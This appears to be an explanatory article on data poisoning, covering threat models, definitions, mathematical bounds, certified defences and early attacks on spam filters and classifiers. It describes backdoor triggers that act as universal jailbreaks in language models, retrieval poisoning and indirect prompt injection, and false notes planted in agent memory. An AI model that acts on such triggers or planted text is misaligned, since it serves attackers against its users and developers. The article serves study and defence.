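# Data poisoning: attacks on machine learning through its training data, and restricting data sharing as a defence

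## What a data attack is and how it differs from an attack on the model

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds, changes or removes training data so that the machine learning model trained on it misbehaves. To build a spam filter, for example, programmers collect examples of spam and ordinary mail instead of writing rules to tell them apart. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the finished system without breaking into it. An item that the attacker wrote or altered, such as an image, a message or a document, is called a poisoned example.

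Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), date the first known data poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Exposure to poisoning grew when developers began to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from all over the web.

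A model-level attack, by contrast, uses a model's inputs, weights or outputs and does not change its training data. The most familiar example is an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. For instance, a few marks on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

### Who can alter a dataset

A security company that wants a program to sort malicious files from harmless ones needs a large set of sample files, a label for each, somewhere to keep them, computers to train the program, and a supply of fresh samples afterwards, because malware changes. Different people can interfere at each stage.

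The samples come from outside the company. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, attackers can submit files to the threat-intelligence platforms that collect malware, so the people the classifier is meant to catch can supply part of its training set. The same problem arises wherever data describe an adversary. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Belfer Center report by Marcus Comiter, gives the example of a military that records the radar signatures of enemy aircraft. Trustworthy equipment and secure storage don't help if the enemy altered its aircraft before the recording, and it can do so merely because it suspects that someone is collecting data. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to a language model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words)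 for efficient training, which is more text than any staff of human checkers could read.

An attacker who controls the labels can mark malicious files as harmless, a method called label flipping. In the malware case, the labels often come from antivirus signatures, which the attacker does not control. The attacker can then use only clean-label poisoning, in which the harm lies in the content of the examples and every label is one a human checker would accept. Where people label the data, an attacker can also work through them. The Belfer Center report warned that military datasets might come to depend on large numbers of non-expert labellers or on outside firms, and that whoever cleans and formats the data can also steal or corrupt it.

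The company may then publish its collection, or save money by using someone else's. One alteration to a shared dataset can affect every model trained on it. Publishers of large web datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can therefore serve something different from what the publisher saw. Publishers can guard against this with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. Checking the hashes reveals later substitutions, but not examples that were already bad when the publisher computed them.

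In storage, the threat is an intruder or an employee with permission to write to the files, which is an ordinary computer security problem. Vassilev and colleagues list access controls among the measures against poisoning. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, argues that access controls and encryption would not adequately deal with poisoning, and that developers need ways to filter the data itself. Both are right, but about different attackers. Access controls stop an intruder from rewriting the sample files, but they don't stop a poisoned file that arrives by the normal route. For that, the company would need at least provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it.

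The people who run the training code can also do damage, even without touching the data. NIST describes an attack in which someone manipulates the random numbers used in training to lower accuracy on chosen categories. Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses mostly text collected from the web. Fine-tuning then uses smaller, chosen datasets to shape how the model behaves. Developers may gather fine-tuning examples and ratings from many people, any of whom could be hostile. Federated learning adds still more potential attackers, because its participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Each one therefore controls both a private dataset and the software that computes the update.

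The last opportunity to poison the data comes after release, when the company retrains the model on new samples or user feedback. For example, detectors that protect industrial plants often retrain on readings from the plant to keep up with gradual drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later. In the recorded cases that Vassilev and colleagues review, including manipulated chatbots, the attackers all acted after an initial release and relied on continual updates.

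### What attackers want and what limits them

Let D be the clean data and P the poisoned examples. Training finds the weights θ(D ∪ P) that minimise the error on the combined data. The attacker picks P to maximise some score A(θ(D ∪ P)), where what A measures depends on the aim of the poisoning. This is a bilevel problem, since one optimisation (training) sits inside another (the attacker's). Evasion is simpler because θ stays fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change δ to one input x such that the model gets x + δ wrong.

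If A is the model's error on ordinary inputs, the attacker aims for general degradation. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because users lose a working system. The Belfer Center report describes one use for it. If an alarm goes off for every stray cat, its operators will switch it off, and a real intruder can then walk in. General degradation is the easiest damage to notice, because it shows up in routine accuracy tests.

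A targeted error is harder to detect. Here A covers only a few inputs chosen by the attacker. In the same report's toy example, a face recognition system should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of Alice's training pictures with pictures of Bob, and the system lets Bob in as Alice. Its accuracy on everyone else can stay the same, so its average accuracy over many faces may not reveal the error.

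A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a trigger is present. The attacker chooses the trigger instead of particular inputs. It can be a word, a pattern or a situation, and the classic example is a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker usually has to plant the poisoned examples and later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. In a language model, a trigger word can work as a universal jailbreak, making the model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse.

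Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, they also need to report the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a backdoor that ruins ordinary performance would soon be noticed.

These aims overlap. Some attacks target a subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features, and so fall between a targeted error and general degradation. Poisoning can also be used for espionage. The NIST report cites work in which planted examples made it easier to infer confidential facts about the rest of the training set, such as what fraction of records had a sensitive attribute.

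An attacker's power depends first on what they can change. Someone who sets both the content and the label of an example can do more than someone who sets only the content. This is why clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker sets only the content, typically need more poisoned examples.

A data attack also depends on how much of the data the attacker can change. The usual measure is the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. With n clean and m poisoned examples, it is m/(n + m). The rate can vary with the unit used. If 1,000 messages in a set of one million are poisoned, and each is ten times as long as the average clean message, the poison rate is 0.1 per cent counted in examples and about 1 per cent counted in tokens. Comparing experiments that use different units can mislead by a similar factor.

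Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its training settings. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. Gray-box attacks lie anywhere in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers make them to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge can train a substitute model, craft poisoned examples against it, and hope that they also work on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues describe this transfer as the most popular gray-box method for degrading a model.

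### Data attacks beside model-level attacks

Evasion, tampering with weights and stealing a model are the model-level attacks that matter most for comparison.

| | Data poisoning | Evasion | Tampering with weights | Stealing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before or during training, including retraining after release | After release | During training, or whenever the model file sits in storage or moves between machines | After release through queries, or whenever someone can copy the file |
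| Access needed | A way to add, change or remove training data | Control of an input; knowledge of the model helps | Write access to the model or its training code, or a place in a federated learning scheme | Permission to send queries, or a break-in |
| How long the harm lasts | As long as the model, or another model trained on the same data, stays in use, though some backdoors fade | One altered input at a time; the weakness remains | Until someone replaces or repairs the model | Indefinitely, since nobody can recall a secret |
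| How to repair it | Find the poison, remove it and retrain, or try to remove its effect from the weights | No simple patch; special training helps at a cost in accuracy | Restore a clean copy, if one exists | Limit further queries, or replace the model |

Data poisoning stands out in the row on repair. A model is a file, as the Belfer Center report stresses, so if an intruder replaces it, the owner can restore it from a backup. A backup of a poisoned model doesn't help, because the backed-up copy learned from the same data. The owner has to work out which of perhaps millions of examples did the damage. Poison forensics, a technique in the NIST review, tries to do this by tracing misbehaviour seen after release back to the examples that caused it. Other methods delete parts of the network or fine-tune it on clean data. They cost less than full retraining but give weaker assurance that the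 poison is gone.

The harm from a data attack does not always last. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors planted through federated learning fade if the hostile participants stop taking part regularly. But they also cite experiments in which backdoors in ready-made models survived both fine-tuning by later users and extra safety training, so how long a particular backdoor lasts needs to be measured.

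Evasion has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The attacker must alter each input or find a pattern that works on many, and the model still recognises an unaltered stop sign. But there may be no faulty component to remove, and Comiter went as far as to say that such weaknesses cannot be patched. The NIST report is slightly more hopeful. It lists adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, among the few defences that have held up under attack. This takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the report also treats the problem as open.

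Stealing a model does not change its behaviour, so the victims may never notice. Theft also helps with the other attacks, because it gives a black-box attacker something closer to white-box access. According to the NIST review, attackers cannot copy a model perfectly through queries alone, but researchers have used queries to recover one layer of commercial language models.

### Where different sources draw the line

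Sources define "poisoning" differently. Comiter's Belfer Center report divides all attacks into input attacks, which manipulate what goes into a finished system, and poisoning attacks, which corrupt the system itself. Its poisoning category includes corrupting datasets, abusing the learning algorithm (federated learning is the main example) and replacing a sound model file with a bad one. Under this definition, a hacker can commit poisoning without touching any training data.

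NIST's 2025 taxonomy also has a broad class of poisoning attacks, but divides it by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in data poisoning and the model and its weights in model poisoning. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, instead sort attacks on language models by entry point. Data-based attacks modify training or fine-tuning data, and prompt-based attacks modify what the model receives when it is answering. They also classify attacks by phase and by the attacker's knowledge. Sherman defines "data" more broadly, counting seven data components in the AI supply chain, including models, their weights and the interfaces programs use to access them, so stealing a weights file is a data security problem under Sherman's scheme but a model-level attack under NIST's.

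The choice of scheme affects incident counts, because Comiter classifies a swapped model file as poisoning, NIST as model poisoning, and Sherman as a failure of data security. NIST's division is the most useful for judging restrictions on data, because rules about who may contribute training data can only stop attacks that pass through training data.

Some attacks are hard to classify. Suppose a firm pays a contractor to train a model, and the contractor delivers one with a backdoor. The contractor may have used poisoned examples, changed the training code, built the backdoor into the network's structure or edited the weights afterwards, and the customer may be unable to tell which from the delivered file. Only the use of poisoned examples is data poisoning, but the distinction hardly matters to the customer, because the contractor would have been the one applying any rule about whose data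 to accept. It makes more sense to treat the whole case as a supply-chain attack on the model, and to defend against it by choosing contractors carefully and testing the delivered model.

Retrieval poisoning means planting false text in the sources that a model consults when it answers. It leaves the model's training untouched, so it does not count as data poisoning. Many chatbots consult such sources through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom, in which a single crafted document in such a collection was enough to serve several different aims. They classify the technique as indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a resource that the system will read, rather than as data poisoning. The definitions of Villa and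 colleagues lead to the same result, since the planted text reaches the model only when it answers.

A simple way to check such a classification is to delete the planted text and ask the question again. If the wrong answer disappears without retraining, the text was working through retrieval. If it persists, the falsehood may have reached the weights. The same web page can work through both routes, since a search tool might fetch it this week and a crawler might collect it for next year's pretraining.

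Stored memory in AI agents is the least settled case. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker who gets a false note into that store, perhaps through a web page the agent reads during an unrelated task, can influence sessions long after the page has gone. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not data poisoning as defined above, and deleting the note ends its influence. But it persists more like poisoning, and the owner has to find the note before deleting it. If the developer later uses the agent's records for fine-tuning, the false note becomes a poisoned training example.

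Existing classifications are of little help here. NIST's 2025 edition mentions memory only as a feature that agents may have, and Sherman leaves agents out for simplicity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor to the NIST document, appeared on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, indexes them separately, and is open for public comment until 18 December.

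### Two meanings of sharing data

"Sharing data" can mean accepting data from others or releasing one's own, and the two carry different risks. Accepting data gives outsiders some control over what the model learns, which can allow them to poison it. If a training set is released, outsiders can use it to build a copy of the model, as the Belfer Center report explains, and then use the copy to design altered inputs that also fool the original. They can also use the released data to craft more effective poison, if they have some way of getting it into the model's training data.

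A restriction in one direction may therefore do nothing in the other. A company can keep its training set secret and still fill it with text from the open web, where an attacker can add a page without seeing the rest of the set. Conversely, anyone can study a public dataset, but if outsiders cannot edit it and every file has a published hash, it is fairly well protected against later tampering. Secrecy has limits even against copying. In the radar example, the enemy can assemble a similar dataset by recording its own aircraft, and Comiter suggests that such an application may be a poor candidate for AI.

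The two meanings conflict most in federated learning. The method appeals to hospitals because they can train a joint model without releasing their patients' records. But the central server has to accept updates computed from records it cannot inspect, so the secrecy that protects patients also hides any participant who wants to poison the model.

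## Mathematical results on how much harm corrupted data can do

Suppose a server collects 1,000 numbers from participants it cannot check, and its owner wants to know the typical value. The honest numbers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Ten participants are hostile, which makes the poison rate 1 per cent, and each sends one million. The average is now about 10,099. If each had sent one billion, the average would be about ten million. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, moves only from 100 to about 100.13, and sending larger numbers would not move it further.

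If a share ε of the numbers is poisoned and every poisoned number equals V, the average moves by ε(V − μ), where μ is the honest average. The attacker chooses V, so the shift has no limit. If the honest numbers are normally distributed, the median moves by at most σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where σ is their standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below z standard deviations from its centre. For small ε this is about 1.25εσ, and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) contains a proof with the same constant, √(π/2). An attacker who can replace honest numbers, rather than only add false ones, can move the median about twice as far. Added numbers can move the median by only about two standard deviations even when they make up 49 per cent of the data, but at one half the shift has no limit. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*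 (2024), no other estimator improves on the median by more than a constant factor when the poisoned share is between a fifth and a half.

Collecting more data does not reduce the error caused by poison if the poison rate stays the same. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the median's error for n numbers as at most a constant times (1/√n + ε) standard deviations, where ε is the poison rate. With 1,000 numbers, chance typically moves the median by about 0.4, three times as much as the ten attackers do. With a million numbers, chance moves it by about 0.01, while the same share of attackers still moves it by 0.13.

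Training a model is more like estimating many averages at once. At each step, the training algorithm averages the corrections computed from a batch of examples, and each correction contains one number for every weight. Simple remedies work badly with so many numbers. If each example consists of d numbers, an honest example typically lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in every number add up. Poisoned examples can all lie in the same direction at that same distance, so that none looks more extreme than an honest example. If they make up a fraction ε of the data, they move the average by about ε√d standard deviations. With 1 per cent of examples poisoned and 10,000 numbers per example, the average moves by about one standard deviation.

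Kamath explains that discarding far-off points still leaves an error of this order. Tukey's median, a generalisation of the ordinary median, avoids an error this large, but computing it is NP-hard and so impractical even for moderate d. In 2016 a team that included Kamath found a method that runs in reasonable time and has an error of order ε√log(1/ε), however large d is. Poison that moves the average a long way must also increase the data's spread in some direction, so the method searches for directions with too much spread.

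These guarantees assume that the uncorrupted data are well behaved, for example normally distributed or with a known limit on their spread. Nobody has shown that the corrections computed from web text meet this assumption. Even an accurate average does not guarantee a safe model, because a planted falsehood can be statistically ordinary in every respect.

### How much corruption learning can survive

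For classifiers there is a limit that no training method can beat. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability ε, an attacker substitutes anything at all for the next example. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. The learner must nevertheless keep its error below some target α, on positive and negative examples alike and whatever the mix of honest data. Kearns and Li proved that this is possible only if

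ε < α/(1 + α).

The bound is usually written as ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error. A learner can reach a target error of 10 per cent only if the attacker controls less than about 9.1 per cent of the examples.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. For example, a spam filter might have to classify two disputed kinds of message, newsletters and invoices. In town A, newsletters are spam and invoices are ordinary mail, while in town B the reverse is true. In each town, the disputed kind makes up 10 per cent of the genuine spam, and the rest is obvious spam. An attacker controls one eleventh of the spam examples and makes them all invoices in town A, or all newsletters in town B. The genuine disputed messages are 10 per cent of the remaining ten elevenths, which is also one eleventh of the total. So in both towns the spam examples are one eleventh newsletters, one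 eleventh invoices and nine elevenths obvious spam. The attacker corrupts the examples of ordinary mail in the same way.

The learner therefore receives the same data in both towns. However it classifies newsletters and invoices, it will be wrong in at least one town, where its error reaches 10 per cent. An attacker with a larger share can do the same by behaving honestly some of the time.

More data can't break the tie. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that learning takes many examples even slightly below the limit. The learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d now measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Halving Δ can therefore quadruple the amount of data needed. The exact threshold applies only to filters that give fixed answers. A filter that tossed a coin over every disputed message would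 be wrong about half of them in either town, for an error of 5 per cent.

The limit is also fairly close to what a learner can achieve. Kearns and Li showed that, given enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error within α whenever the poison rate ε is below α/4, although finding that rule may take impractically long. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the lowest error anyone can guarantee is therefore between about 1 and 4 per cent, or between about 0.5 and 4 per cent if coin tosses are allowed.

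Random errors do much less damage than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy even when nearly half of the labels are flipped at random. Random errors largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all skew the result in the same direction. Developers can therefore learn little about how a system copes with poisoning from how it copes with careless labelling.

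A learner is far more vulnerable when it is given only positive or only negative examples. For rules of the form "A and B and not C" over n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that a learner given only positive examples can reach a target error α only if the attacker's share of the data, ε, is below α/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10 per cent, that share must be below 0.1 per cent.

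The bound concerns average error, which limits its usefulness for large language models. A backdoor whose trigger no ordinary user ever types adds nothing to the average error, so the bound does not rule it out at any poison rate. For example, if an attacker controls one example in 100,000, the bound allows an average error of about 0.001 per cent, but the model could still contain such a backdoor. In experiments on language models, the success of a backdoor has depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data, and the bound does not take that number into account.

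### Finding the worst possible attack

Kearns and Li allow for the worst dataset imaginable. A developer has a particular dataset and wants to know the worst that an attacker could do to it. Let D be n clean examples and let the attacker add a set P of rn poisoned ones, so that the poison rate is r/(1 + r). Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with weights θ fits an example z, and L(θ) for the expected loss on new, clean data. For an attacker who aims at general degradation, the bilevel problem is then:

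choose P to maximise L(θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; z) over all z in D ∪ P.

The attacker has to predict the result of training, because moving one poisoned example changes the trained weights, which may change the best position for all the others. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) notes that finding the best attack exactly is intractable in general. Attackers therefore use heuristics, so a defence that has withstood every known attack may still fail against a stronger one.

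Steinhardt and colleagues got round this by bounding the damage from above. In their set-up the defender first discards every example outside some permitted region and then trains on what is left. Pick any fixed model θ. The attacker can hurt this model most by placing all the poison on the one permitted example that it fits worst. Its total loss, divided by n, is then

U(θ) = (average loss on D) + r × (worst loss on any permitted example).

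Training minimises total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed that of θ. Losses are never negative, so the model's loss on the clean examples cannot exceed its total loss. U(θ) is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss after any attack. For illustration, suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a worst permitted loss of 1.5, and the attacker adds three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones. The upper bound is then 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095.

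The remaining task is to find the θ with the lowest ceiling. The algorithm alternates between finding the permitted example that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit it better. The examples it finds form an actual attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the ceiling allows, the ceiling is tight.

The researchers tried this on simple two-class classifiers, with a filter that removed examples too far from the centre of their class. At first they gave the filter the true centres, which a real defender would not know. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent, even with 30 poisoned examples per hundred clean ones. The certified ceilings were 7 and 10 per cent. On a set of film reviews, three poisoned reviews per hundred clean ones raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent.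 The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gave the attack many ways to construct harmful examples that the filter would not remove.

A realistic filter has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With such a filter and 30 poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, the error rose from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on the dogs and fish. The centres are averages, so they have the weakness shown in the example of the 1,000 numbers at the start of this section. The poison dragged them to one side, and the filter accepted examples it would otherwise have thrown out. With no more than five poisoned examples per hundred, the researchers could still certify both image datasets as safe.

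The ceilings hold only approximately, and only if the training set is large enough to represent new data and the filter does not remove important clean examples. The developer must also calculate them using data known to be clean, so they can help compare defences in advance but cannot provide a guarantee for a system in use. The ceilings are not valid for language models, because the argument needs a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one, where training cannot get stuck above the lowest point. Neural networks do not have such losses, and Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Their method can still suggest attacks on a neural network.

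### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a guarantee that does work for neural networks, because it assumes almost nothing about how they learn. The defender goes through four steps:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
2. Use the remainder after dividing that number by k to assign the example to one of k parts.
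3. Train a separate model on each part, without letting it see the others.
4. Give every new input to all k models, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. This holds only if each example's part depends on that example alone. If the defender assigned examples to parts in turn, one extra example at the start would move all the others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random numbers that training uses.

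If 150 of 250 models vote for "stop sign", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for other things, the gap between the top two is 60. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and so narrows the gap by two. After 29 poisoned examples, "stop sign" still wins by 121 to 119. A thirtieth ties the vote at 120 each, and the result depends on the rule for ties. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of whichever class comes earlier in a fixed list. If N₁ is the winner's count and N₂ the runner-up's, the number of poisoned examples guaranteed not to change the answer is (N₁ − N₂)/2 rounded down, with one first subtracted from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. Here that gives 30 if "stop sign" would win a tie and 29 if "speed limit" would.

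Each example added or removed counts as one change. Altering an existing example counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new one in another. The 29 changes therefore cover only 14 altered images.

A larger k allows a larger guarantee, up to k/2, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so.

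| Dataset | Training images | Models (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Nine images in 50,000 is a poison rate of about 0.02 per cent, and tolerating that many lowers accuracy to 70 per cent. The method does far better if the defender can assume that only the labels may be corrupted. Every model can then learn from all the images, using only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote in this version was 89 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels.

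The poor result on photographs may be due to the task rather than the method. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, tasks that need many clean examples are hard to protect by any method. Splitting and voting would then come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the separate models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

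The guarantee extends to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not be able to fool the models without poisoned training data. Otherwise, the attack would be evasion, and the vote would be wrong before any poisoning.

This method is hard to apply to the pretraining of a large language model. The developer would have to train hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the text, and run all of them for every answer. The guarantee also depends on the number of poisoned examples, not the number of attackers, so one person who publishes a thousand pages may put text in hundreds of parts of the training data. Assigning all the text from a website to the same part would help against an attacker with a single site. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, but a chatbot can phrase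 the same answer in countless ways.

Researchers have begun to certify models that generate open-ended text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) introduces certificates that give the smallest number of training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token in a model's output. Its tests include guarantees for an agent's tool calls when 0.5 per cent of the data is poisoned, and others for models trained on human preferences. These are much smaller problems than protecting everything a chatbot might write after training on the open web.

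### How general quality falls as the poison rate rises

Guarantees give the worst case, but a developer may also want to know how much a model's general quality suffers if, say, the poison rate doubles. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined this for language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. They trained each on about 9 to 40 billion tokens, mostly web text, and inserted chat exchanges in which a fixed trigger led to either random characters or a passage in French. For each poisoned model they also trained a clean one in the same way, then compared the perplexity of the two on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a rise from 20 to 21, for example, is a loss of 5 per cent. They did not measure whether the trigger worked, and they used higher poison rates, counted in tokens, than studies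 of backdoors do.

Standard theory makes a definite prediction. Consider a model with a single weight θ. Let the loss be θ²/2 on clean examples, which is lowest at 0, and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned ones, which is lowest at 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The weight moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss rises only to ε²/2, because the bottom of the bowl is nearly flat. Twice the poison does four times the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that the same happens with any number of weights, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean model sits exactly at the bottom of a properly curved bowl. Under those conditions the damage is generally proportional to ε², and a fractional power is impossible.

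Their training runs did not fit this. The damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. The exponent started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. This matters when extrapolating from a test, because cutting the poison rate to 1/10 cuts the damage to 1/100 if a is 2, but only to about 1/32 if a is 1.5.

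Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause could be heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Suppose the chance that some quantity exceeds u falls off as u⁻ᑫ, and the learner ignores whatever lies beyond a cut-off τ. Raising τ preserves more of the clean information, so the error from the cut-off shrinks as τ⁻⁽ᑫ⁻¹⁾. But it also gives each poisoned example more influence, so the error from poison grows as ετ. The two errors are equal when τ is about ε⁻¹ᐟᑫ. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it scales as ε to the power 2 − 2/q. This exponent is 4/3 when q = 3, and it approaches the familiar 2 as the tails get lighter.

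This calculation assumes plenty of clean data about everything the model has to learn. Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which each feature appears in only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can dominate a feature. The exponent becomes q/(q + 2), which is 0.6 for q = 3. Because this exponent is below 1, even a very low poison rate does disproportionate harm.

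It is still uncertain whether any of this explains the language models. Real pretraining has no explicit cut-off. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping after a limited time acts like one, because training changes the weights quickly in some directions and very slowly in others, where the loss is nearly flat. In a model with 168 million weights, they found the heavy-tailed pattern of nearly flat directions that their argument depends on. They present the rest as a modelling hypothesis, which also requires the length of training to match a particular time that they could not control.

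A simpler possible explanation for exponents between 1 and 2 is that the model has not finished training. Its loss is then not at a minimum, so poison causes some damage in direct proportion to ε as well as damage proportional to ε². Over a narrow range of poison rates, the sum of these two terms can look much like a single fractional power. Halder and colleagues include a linear term in their analysis but argue that it does not account for the exponents in their larger models. They list much lower poison rates as needing further experiments, which would help to settle this because a linear term would dominate there.

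## Experiments on spam filters and image classifiers

Between 2008 and 2018, experiments on spam filters and image classifiers established the main techniques of data poisoning. The models were small, so researchers could retrain them many times and compare each poisoned model with a clean one.

### Poisoning a spam filter by email

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free program that sorts email into spam, legitimate and unsure. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive, so an attacker can poison the training data by sending email. They also assumed that the attacker could write the body of each message but not its headers, and that the organisation would correctly label every attack email as spam.

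SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the score is

s/(s + h),

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "audit" appears in 20 legitimate emails and two spam ones. Its score is about 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, the score rises to about 0.83. A word that appears in 80 per cent of both kinds of email stays at about 0.5, and SpamBayes ignores words that close to the middle. The attack therefore works through less common words, which do most to tell legitimate mail from spam.

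Nelson and colleagues tested what they called a dictionary attack, in which the attacker knows only the language of the victim's mail and fills each email with tens of thousands of words. A list of the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The researchers started with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails, or 1 per cent of the total, made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

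That 1 per cent is a share of messages. With twice as many attack emails, the poison contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the genuine mail, or about 86 per cent of the total. The experiment shows that a few enormous messages can ruin a filter.

A focused attack aims to block one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and employees, and sends spam that includes them. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails and 5,000 genuine ones. (They give the proportion as 16 per cent, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets.

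The researchers also tested a defence that discards any email that makes the filter noticeably worse at sorting existing mail. It caught every dictionary attack email without discarding any ordinary spam. It could not identify the focused attack emails, because they caused the filter to misclassify a message that had not yet arrived.

### Moving a single training point

The attackers in the SpamBayes tests chose their words by simple rules. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead calculated how to make one training example as harmful as possible. A support vector machine is a classifier that tries to separate two classes with the widest possible gap. The attack uses gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction increases some quantity fastest:

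1. Copy an image from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the classifier with this image included, and measure its loss on a separate set of images.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the poisoned image would change that loss after retraining.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat from step 2 until it stops rising.

Step 3 is the difficult one because changing the poisoned image also changes the trained model (the bilevel problem). Biggio and colleagues used the fact that a support vector machine's solution shifts smoothly as one training point moves, as long as the same examples still determine the boundary. This let them derive a formula for the effect of each small change to the image, without retraining the classifier for every one.

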